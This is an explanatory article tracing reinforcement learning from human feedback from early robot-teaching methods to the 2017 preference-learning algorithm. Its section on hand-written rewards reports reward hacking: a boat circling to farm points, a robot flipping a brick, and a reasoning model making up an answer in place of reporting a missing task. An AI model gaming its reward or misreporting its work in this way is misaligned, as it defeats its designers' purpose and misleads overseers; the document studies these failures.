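# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from robot teaching to ChatGPT and back to robots

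## How a machine can learn a task from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system to behave in ways that people judge to be good. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula, as with a polite reply or a well-folded shirt. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that the network scores highly. Researchers developed the method on robots and video games, then applied it to text. It became widely known in November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained in this way.

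### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions that brought high rewards become more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At every step, the thermostat reads the temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. At the start, the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds, the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without anyone having programmed that rule.

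A trajectory is the record of one attempt, state and action by turns from start to finish, and a segment is a short stretch of it. Training aims at the total reward of a whole trajectory, because the steps that matter often pay nothing at the time: a robot has to cross the kitchen before it can put a mug in the sink. In symbols, training looks for the policy π with the largest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

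where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and T is the number of steps. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The E stands for an average over the trajectories that the policy might produce. In current systems the policy is usually a large neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's internal numbers.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

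A reward for stacking two toy bricks is harder to write than the thermostat's, which takes one line. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for everything else, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack a brick and so the reward stayed at zero. They then added smaller rewards for partial progress, called shaping rewards. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for raising the brick at least 3 centimetres off the table, and the full 1 for stacking it.

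The partial rewards caused failures of their own. Some policies gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others never let go, because doing so would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. One policy flipped the brick over. The code measured the brick's height from the wrong point, so an upturned brick lying on the table counted as lifted. (The reward was a fixed amount above a 3-centimetre threshold, though people often retell the story with a reward that grew with height. A co-author of *Specification gaming*, the essay that spread the story, later clarified this in a comment.) After Popov and colleagues added a reward that rose smoothly as the brick neared its destination, the arm learned the whole task, and their finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starts. Hand-written rewards can work, then, but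 they take several rounds of watching the arm and correcting the reward.

The best-known failure occurred in the video game CoastRunners, where players score points by hitting targets along a racecourse. Engineers at OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the trained policy instead steered the boat into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did.

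Researchers use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming for behaviour like this, which meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had collected around 60 examples when they wrote *Specification gaming*. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort such cases by where the flaw is. Sometimes it is in the reward. A StarCraft II benchmark rewarded damage to enemy shields, so the policies spared enemies they could have killed, let the shields regenerate and then shot them down again. In other cases the reward is reasonable but the environment allows unintended behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The first kind needs a new reward and the second a repaired simulator, but the two can overlap. The boat's trick needed both the points and a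 lagoon where targets reappeared.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, meaning what the designer wanted. It adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree by that standard. Better algorithms do not fix this and may well make it worse because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a strong learner can find a loophole that a weak one misses. The problem also occurs outside games. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a data-entry test in which one task is missing, and the gaming behaviour is to make up an answer instead of reporting the gap.

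Anybody who watched the boat for ten seconds could have seen that something was wrong. Human feedback can help in such cases because it is often easier to judge whether an outcome is right than to specify it in advance. OpenAI guessed that a very small amount of human evaluation might have kept the boat out of the lagoon.

### Language models as policies

The same vocabulary applies to language models as to robot controllers. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It learns to do this in pretraining, a long first stage of predicting the next token across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is any later, usually smaller, round of training that changes how the same network behaves.

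Lambert shows the difference with a single prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, wrote "George W. Bush" and went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar, as if continuing a web page. Tülu 3 405B, whose fine-tuning included RLHF, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had learned the fact, but fine-tuning changed how the model used it.

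In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished answer. This differs from the robot's case in three ways. Training starts from a capable pretrained model rather than from random behaviour. Each new state is just the old text with a token added, with no physics involved. And the model normally receives one undiscounted reward for the whole answer, so many implementations treat the answer as a single action. This is convenient but rather crude, because a single number for several hundred tokens doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered the reward.

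### Four kinds of human input

People can teach a machine a task by showing it what to do, stepping in while it works, scoring its attempts, or choosing between two of them. Two examples illustrate the differences: a robot arm that has to put a cup on a shelf, and a language model that has to answer a patient who asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" A good answer tells the patient to check with a doctor or pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of some of those drugs.

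A demonstration is an example of the whole task. A person guides the passive robot's arm from the table to the shelf by hand, or steers it by remote control. For the patient's question, a doctor writes out a full answer. The machine learns from these examples which action goes with which state. The simplest way to use them is to train the policy to copy them, which is called behavioural cloning for robots and supervised fine-tuning for language models. The person must be able to perform the task, and to do so through the machine's body. Someone who shelves cups every day may be clumsy with a joystick and a mechanical gripper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that a system trained on demonstrations struggles to outdo its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

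In an intervention, the machine acts and a person takes over when it goes wrong. For example, if the arm carries the cup towards the shelf a little too low, the supervisor pushes it up before the cup hits the edge. A doctor reading the model's draft stops at "Yes, that is perfectly safe" and rewrites from there. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, store each correction as a pair: the path the robot was following and the shorter stretch that the person changed. Interventions teach the machine what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to, because a flawless demonstration never contains those situations.

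This requires the supervisor to notice the trouble in time and know a better move, and neither is certain. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) acknowledges that its method assumes an expert who always knows the best correction, and *OHP-RL* (2026) notes that corrections need not be the best available. The handover itself can also do damage. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, cites work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the robot's hand jump abruptly, so it treats interventions as a mixture of good and bad data. Giving corrections is easier for the doctor, who can take time over a draft, than for someone supervising a robot that is dropping a cup.

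People can give numerical ratings without being able to do the task themselves. A rater watches the arm finish and gives 6 out of 10 because the cup stands too near the edge, or gives the medical answer 4 out of 10 because the warning sits at the bottom of a long paragraph. The same performance should get the same mark on Monday and on Friday, and from a colleague too. This is hard because, as Kaufmann and colleagues observe, a judgement of one behaviour in isolation has no reference point. The machine learns how good the attempt was but not how to improve it. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot teaching, describes this as the difference between evaluative and corrective feedback. Marking every movement would give finer guidance, but no rater could keep up.

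A comparison needs no rating scale. The rater sees two attempts, one with the cup upright in the middle of the shelf and one with the cup on its side, and picks the better one. Or the rater reads two answers, one that tells the patient to go ahead and take ibuprofen and one that sends the patient to a pharmacist. Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons are less prone to bias and inconsistency than absolute ratings. The rater still has to recognise which option is better. Almost anyone can do this for the cup, but a rater with no medical knowledge may well prefer the confident wrong answer about ibuprofen, and the machine will learn that preference as readily as a correct one.

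Comparisons also carry little information. A demonstration of one 7.5-second attempt by the brick-stacking arm would contain 1,350 numbers, many of them redundant, because the attempt has 150 steps with nine joint and finger speeds each. A comparison of two such attempts gives only one answer, left or right. A network trained on so little information can easily credit the wrong feature of the preferred attempt, which Kaufmann and colleagues call causal confusion. The two attempts must also be comparable, which is doubtful if the cup started on the table in one and in the sink in the other. Some experiments discard such a pair if the rater declines to judge it. A statistical formula from the 1950s turns many of these choices into a numerical score.

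A teacher can combine several kinds of input. Mehta and Losey imagine a factory worker who guides a robot arm through attaching a chair leg, later corrects only the angle of the leg, and finally ranks the robot's own attempts. Their method trains a single reward model, a network that scores behaviour, on all three. It assumes that whatever the person did is better than slight variations on it, so the computer generates distorted copies of a demonstrated path and the network learns to score the original above them. Demonstrations and corrections can then be used as comparisons, just like the rankings.

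### What "human in the loop" means

In training, "human in the loop" means that people supply input repeatedly while the system learns. Demonstrations recorded beforehand and never added to are human data, but using them doesn't put a human in the loop. In RLHF, as Kaufmann and colleagues define it, people set the objective and keep refining it during training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses an objective fixed in advance. The learner need not wait for each judgement, and the raters need not be present throughout.

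Outside machine learning, "human in the loop" often describes a person who approves what a finished system does, such as a pharmacist who reads each answer before the patient sees it or an operator who presses a button before a robot arm moves. This approval can stop a bad action, but it doesn't change the policy, so the system will propose the same action again unless somebody records the refusals and trains on them. Human input during training affects everything the model does later, but it doesn't mean that anyone checks individual actions. A company may truthfully describe a model as trained with humans in the loop when nobody is watching it now. People who correct robots on the job do both, because taking over from the robot prevents a mistake and also produces training data.

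### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF for language models usually has three stages, a pattern that OpenAI set in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. First, people write demonstrations of good answers, and a pretrained model learns to copy them. Second, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, raters compare them, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Third, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer in place of human raters, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A deduction from the score, called the KL penalty, grows as the model moves away from its state at the start of this stage.

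## Teaching robots by demonstration, correction and approval before 2017

Roboticists had built most parts of this method before 2017, though usually one at a time and for machines with very simple tasks. The first part they built was learning by copying demonstrations.

### Copying a driver

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a neural network that steered the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, along real roads. The name stands for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. Pomerleau first trained the network on computer-drawn roads, but the drawings took about six hours of computing time to generate, and the network went wrong on bends sharper than the drawn ones. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a quicker method that trains the network while a person drives.

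The computer shrinks the camera picture to 30 by 32 pixels. These feed a network of five hidden units, which feed 30 output units, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. As the person drives, the computer adjusts the network's connections so that its output for the current picture moves closer to the person's steering direction. After about five minutes of this at 4 miles an hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles an hour, including on stretches of road it had not trained on. Its runs covered up to half a mile, ending where the road ended or came to a difficult junction.

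This is behavioural cloning. Its weakness is that a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the data contains no views from near the verge and no examples of steering back. When the network makes a small error, the van drifts and the camera shows a view unlike anything in the training data, so the next error is likely to be larger.

Pomerleau foresaw this problem. His computer made 14 shifted copies of every camera picture, seven to each side in steps of 25 centimetres, and calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the driver's line from each position. The copies provided examples of mistakes the driver had not made and how to correct them. This works for a road because a program can calculate how the scene would look from a metre further left. It is much harder for a robot arm that has just knocked over a cup, because somebody would have to work out both what the camera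 would see and what a competent person would do next.

### DAgger: labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put numbers on the problem and proposed a general remedy. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step costs something between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Let π* be the expert's policy and π a copy that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. Writing C for the expected total cost of an attempt, they give the guarantee

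$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound contains T² because the copy might slip at any of T steps, each with probability ε, and a slip may leave it lost for the rest of the attempt, which can be nearly T steps long. With T = 100 and an error rate of 1 per cent, T²ε is 100. The guarantee is then useless, because it would hold even if the copy made a mistake at every step.

Real tasks usually produce fewer mistakes than that. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training, the previous item is always correct. In use, the program relies on its own previous output, so one mistake leads to errors in the predictions that follow. With a 1 per cent error rate in training, the formula for this example gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items, whereas the training error alone would suggest one.

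Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task. The computer records each situation with the expert's action, and a first policy learns to copy them.
2. That policy performs the task, mistakes included. For every situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action that would have been right.
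3. The computer adds these new pairs to all the old ones and trains a fresh policy on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. At the end, the engineer keeps whichever policy did best in a test.

In some versions, the expert also takes the controls part of the time in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the training data with useless situations.

If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations that it reaches itself, the guarantee becomes

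$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the cost just counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1. A task of 100 steps with a 1 per cent error rate then brings one expected mistake, against the 100 that the guarantee for plain copying allows.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its error rate covers situations where something has already gone wrong, and being right 99 per cent of the time is harder there. The value of u also depends on the task. A kart that drifts can steer back, so u stays small. If a cup has smashed, no expert can recover, so u may be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. The proof that DAgger finds such a policy requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, adds a constant to the error bound,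 and assumes a training objective with a single well-defined minimum (a strongly convex one). Simple linear models can meet this condition, but deep neural networks generally don't.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A human expert supplied the steering, and the learner was a linear formula applied to a 25-by-19-pixel image. Plain copying did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which used one lap of labels per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier iterative method, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program played the expert, the copying policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so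 the data had no example of what to do when Mario was right up against one.

The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue to the next. Plain copying identified 83.6 per cent of characters correctly, and DAgger 85.5 per cent. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, because the picture of the next letter stays the same. How badly errors compound therefore depends on how much of the learner's input comes from its own earlier outputs.

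DAgger is awkward for a human expert, who has to say how to steer a vehicle while the learned policy is steering it. Later robot systems often let the person take control instead.

### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

A policy that copies actions does not represent their goal. If the goal could be recovered from the demonstrations, a robot could use reinforcement learning to pursue it in situations the demonstrator never met. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem of finding the reward function that observed behaviour optimises, assuming the behaviour is optimal. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and learns behaviour from it.

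Inferring a reward from behaviour is hard because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a bonus for entering a place if the robot loses the same amount on leaving. Unlike the zero reward, these two changes are fairly harmless, but other ambiguities matter more. For example, a driver who keeps to the right-hand lane on an empty motorway may like that lane, dislike overtaking or be about to take an exit. All three explanations fit the recording, but they predict different driving once a slow lorry appears ahead.

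Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get good behaviour without settling which reward is the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the engineer has listed, such as "in the right-hand lane" or "in collision". If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w the list of unknown weights, the reward is w · φ(s). The total reward of a policy then depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates:

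$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right], \qquad \text{total reward} = w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

If the learner spends as much time in each lane and in collision as the expert, it earns the same total reward whatever the weights are. More generally, if the distance between their two lists μ is at most ε, their total rewards differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length 1 or less.

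The algorithm starts with a random policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights. The algorithm repeats these two steps, each time looking for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far, until no weights give the expert a lead larger than ε. A person can then look through the policies and choose one, or the computer can mix them at random in proportions that match the expert's totals.

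One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a motorway where every other car was slower. The program used 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in the lane. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided every collision, and the learned policy was in collision about 0.01 per cent of the time. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible and was in collision 11.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for the learned policy. (These percentages weight earlier moments slightly more than later ones.) The learned weight for collisions was correctly negative in the nice style and positive in the nasty one.

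The fifth driving style illustrates this ambiguity. The driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting whatever was in the way. The learned policy did the same, but its weight for collisions came out slightly above zero, meaning that the learned reward slightly favoured crashing. This made no visible difference on that road. However, Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the behaviour will match, so there is no assurance that the weights would work on another road. The same concern applies to any reward learned from people, including the reward models behind chatbots.

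### Live approval: TAMER and COACH

Inverse reinforcement learning still needs somebody who can do the task. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person only has to watch the learner and press one key for approval and another for disapproval.

A program could treat these key presses as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning and try to collect as many as possible over time. Knox and Stone thought this a mistake, because a person who disapproves of a move has already considered where it leads. A Tetris player who sees a piece land badly doesn't wait ten moves to object. TAMER therefore trains a predictor of the person's rating for each action in each state, and simply takes the action with the highest predicted rating. After a rating h, the update for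 a linear predictor is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl(h - w\cdot f(s,a)\bigr)\,f(s,a)$$

where f(s,a) describes the state and action in numbers and α sets the size of the correction. If the person approved more than the predictor expected, the weights move so that it predicts more approval next time. Silence changes nothing, since the trainer may have looked away or gone home.

People also react late. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the learner acts about every 150 milliseconds, so an action is over before a person can press a key to rate it. TAMER therefore spreads the credit over recent actions according to how likely each was to have prompted the rating. Knox and Stone assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every value in between equally likely. If a person presses the key at the end of a step,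 the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

Knox and Stone had nine people use approval to train programs to play Tetris, and told them to expect about ten minutes of practice and 15 minutes for the experiment itself. By the third game, these programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines. For comparison, a learning program without a trainer cleared about 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after some 120 games. The best program, a genetic algorithm, learned nothing in its first 500 games but reached 586,103 lines a game after 3,000. The programs trained by human approval improved very quickly but levelled off at a low score. Most trainers had stopped by the fifth game because they thought they could not teach the program anything more.

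Nineteen people trained learners in Mountain Car, and the four without a computer science background did as well as the other 15 or slightly better. Patience or timing may have mattered more than expertise, though four people are too few to tell. The learners taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than a well-tuned program that learned without a trainer.

TAMER's predictor treats the rating for an action in a given state as fixed. Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this in an online experiment. Participants trained a cartoon dog to walk to a yellow square without stepping on the green ones, and rated every step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first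 two walks, some participants saw a bad dog that trampled the green squares, some an adequate dog that took a detour, and some a good dog that took the shortest route. In the third walk, every dog took the detour.

Participants all saw the same first step in that third walk, but they judged it against the dog's earlier walks. Those who had seen the bad dog gave the step 9.8 on average, those who had seen the adequate dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8.

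MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a rating expresses how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. Reinforcement learning already had a name for that quantity, the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected total reward from following the current policy from state s onward. As the learner adopts a good action, the advantage of that action shrinks towards zero. Earlier researchers had noticed a similar pattern in human trainers, who praise less as training goes on.

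Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore has no predictor of ratings. Each rating f adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The fraction is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Approval moves them in that direction, and disapproval moves them the opposite way. Many later methods for training language models use the same form of update, but with a calculated advantage instead of the trainer's button presses.

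TAMER and COACH behaved differently on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. A co-author trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller. In one test of TAMER, the trainer gave many quick rewards for standing still near a pink ball, then rewarded driving forward when only a cylinder was in view. With both objects present, the robot correctly stood still, but when the trainer gave it one reward, it drove off. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so the predictor lowered its estimate for standing still until it fell below the estimate for driving forward. Under COACH, any approval makes the approved action more likely.

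With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including following the ball and shuttling between the ball and the cylinder. To teach it to approach the cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence. With TAMER, the robot learned three of the five behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons. The evidence is weak because the trainer knew exactly how the algorithm worked.

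COACH's convergence guarantee is also weaker than its name suggests. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that COACH converges to a local optimum (a policy that no small change would improve) if the ratings equal the advantage on average. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for. They proved that a modified version converges.

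### Choosing between attempts

If people rate an attempt against whatever they saw before, one solution is to show them both attempts and ask which is better. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) used comparisons for a different reason, which came from work with swarms of small robots. The desired behaviour is that of the whole swarm, so an expert can neither demonstrate what one robot should do nor write a reward for it, but can still watch two attempts and tell which went better.

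Their earlier method, from 2011, runs in a loop. The robot makes an attempt, the expert says whether it beats the best attempt so far, and the robot updates its estimate of the expert's taste and picks a new policy to try. The computer describes an attempt by the share of time the robot spent in each of a number of typical situations, which it finds by grouping similar sensor and motor readings. If u is that list of shares, the estimated value of the attempt is w · u. The weights w come from solving

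$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{such that}\quad w\cdot u_i^{\text{better}} - w\cdot u_i^{\text{worse}} \ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

In each comparison i, the preferred attempt should score at least one point more than the other. The objective penalizes any shortfall ξ, C sets the size of the penalty, and the first term keeps the weights small. A few better-or-worse answers thus produce a formula that can score attempts the expert has never seen, as the reward model does in RLHF.

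Every comparison costs the expert's time, which makes it worth choosing the next attempt carefully. The 2011 method favoured attempts that seemed good or looked new. APRIL, the 2012 version, considers all the weights that fit the answers so far, and picks the attempt with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\max(w\cdot u,\ w\cdot u^{\text{best}})\bigr]$$

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible and the best attempt so far scores 5 under both. A cautious new attempt would score 6 under both, so its value is 6. A bold one would score 9 under one set and 1 under the other. If the expert dislikes the bold attempt, the robot can fall back on the old best, so the bold attempt's value is the average of 9 and 5, which is 7. APRIL therefore shows the expert the bold one. Evaluating the formula exactly is too slow for realistic cases, so the program solves the fitting problem twice,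 once for each answer the expert might give, and combines the results.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets a monthly drug dose and has to balance tumour size against toxicity. On both tasks, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 attempts, with one yes-or-no answer for each, although inverse reinforcement learning had started with an expert demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning was faster, needing two rounds for the cancer task and about seven for Mountain Car. The expert in both tests was a short program that gave consistent answers throughout, so the experiments give little evidence of how many answers a hesitant person would have to give.

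Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had the expert compare short runs that began in the same state, so that neither run had a better starting point. Their program tries to identify the policy the expert has in mind, treating each answer as uncertain evidence and using what it has learned to select the next question. On four benchmark tasks, they found that questions selected this way could be substantially more efficient than random ones. Akrour and colleagues had noted that an expert might dislike an attempt because of a single fragment, and proposed learning preferences about fragments as future work.

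Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied active questioning to simulated driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Their program generates two short drives, and a person chooses the better one. The program designs each pair so that either choice will rule out as many candidate sets of reward weights as possible. Comparing a clean overtaking manoeuvre with a crash would rule out few, because nearly every candidate predicts the same choice. A more useful pair is a fast drive close to another car and a slow drive far from it. If every choice halved the candidates, 20 choices would reduce a million of them to one. Because people are not that consistent, the program lowers the probability of candidates that conflict with a choice instead of deleting them.

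APRIL's rule is meant to find an attempt that may beat the current best, and the expert's preferences matter only for that purpose. Sadigh and colleagues designed their rule to learn the reward itself, which the car could then use on other roads.

### Small tasks, hand-made features and hours of attention

None of these learners did much. ALVINN chose a steering direction, and the TurtleBot chose one of five movements. APRIL's policy for Mountain Car was a network with 37 adjustable numbers.

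Most of these systems also relied on features that an engineer had chosen in advance. Abbeel and Ng's car used 15 features, so a driver could not have taught it anything they left out, such as smooth braking. MacGlashan and colleagues built the TurtleBot's vision around the colours of one pink ball and one orange-topped cylinder. ALVINN did learn its own features from camera images, and APRIL grouped sensor readings without expert knowledge, but both worked on a very small scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) introduced a successor to COACH that learned from raw pixels in the video game Minecraft instead of hand-made features.

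Human attention was the hardest limit to overcome. At five steering labels a second, the 15 laps DAgger needed come to about 50 minutes of continuous labelling, for one track in one game. TAMER and COACH needed only minutes, but somebody had to watch throughout. Reinforcement learning with large neural networks often takes millions of steps, and ten million steps at the TurtleBot's pace would take nearly 92 hours. Comparisons reduced the need for human attention, because a reward learned from a few of them can keep scoring attempts after the expert has left. The 2017 algorithm combined that idea with deep neural networks, so the learner could practise for far longer than anyone watched.

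## The 2017 experiment: learning a reward from comparisons of robot behaviour

OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, developed the algorithm together. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. They took their basic approach from Akrour and colleagues, but used a deep neural network instead of hand-made features and had raters compare clips of one to two seconds instead of whole attempts. The experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work but less than ten times as much human time, and raters saw less than 1 per cent of what the policy did.

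### Three processes at once

The method trains two networks, a policy and a reward model, through three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a simulator or a game. The reward model predicts a reward for every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. The computer picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a rater, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
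3. The computer refits the reward model to the raters' answers, and the first process starts using the new version.

The processes ran in parallel, so the policy kept training during the three to five seconds a rater needed to compare each pair of clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while a person spent less than an hour judging it.

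The policy moved at random at first, so raters began by comparing random movements. A quarter of the comparisons in the robot tasks came from this stage. After that, raters made fewer and fewer comparisons per hour of robot practice, which left some for behaviour that appeared late in training.

To choose which pairs to show the rater, the system trained three copies of the reward model, each on a different random sample of the rater's answers. It drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the rater those for which the copies' predictions differed most. The policy's reward was the average of the three predictions.

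### From choices to a reward

Suppose the reward model gives each step a predicted reward, and let R₁ and R₂ be the sums for the first and second clip. To turn these sums into a prediction about the rater, give each clip a strength of e^R, which is positive even when R is negative, and assume that the rater picks each clip in proportion to its strength:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

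Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by e^{R₁} gives the second, which depends only on the gap between the sums. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In much the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The rewards are unknown at the start, and the computer has to find them from the answers. For each pair, the formula gives some probability to the answer that the rater actually gave. Multiplying these probabilities over all pairs gives the probability of the whole record, and the best reward model is the one that makes it largest. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The result is the cross-entropy loss:

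$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \bigl[\mu_1 \ln P(1\succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2\succ 1)\bigr]$$

If the rater picked the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and these values are swapped if the rater picked the second. For a tie, both are ½. The computer discards pairs marked "can't tell".

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, split evenly between the two clips, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05.

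Take two clips of a walking robot. In the first it strides forward and the predicted rewards add up to 3. In the second it stumbles and they add up to 1. The strengths are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the formula predicts that the rater will choose the first clip with probability 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. With the allowance for random answers, this falls to 0.84. The loss then depends on the rater's answer:

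| Rater's answer | Loss without the allowance | Loss with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First clip (striding) | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Second clip (stumbling) | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Tie | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Can't tell | pair discarded | pair discarded |

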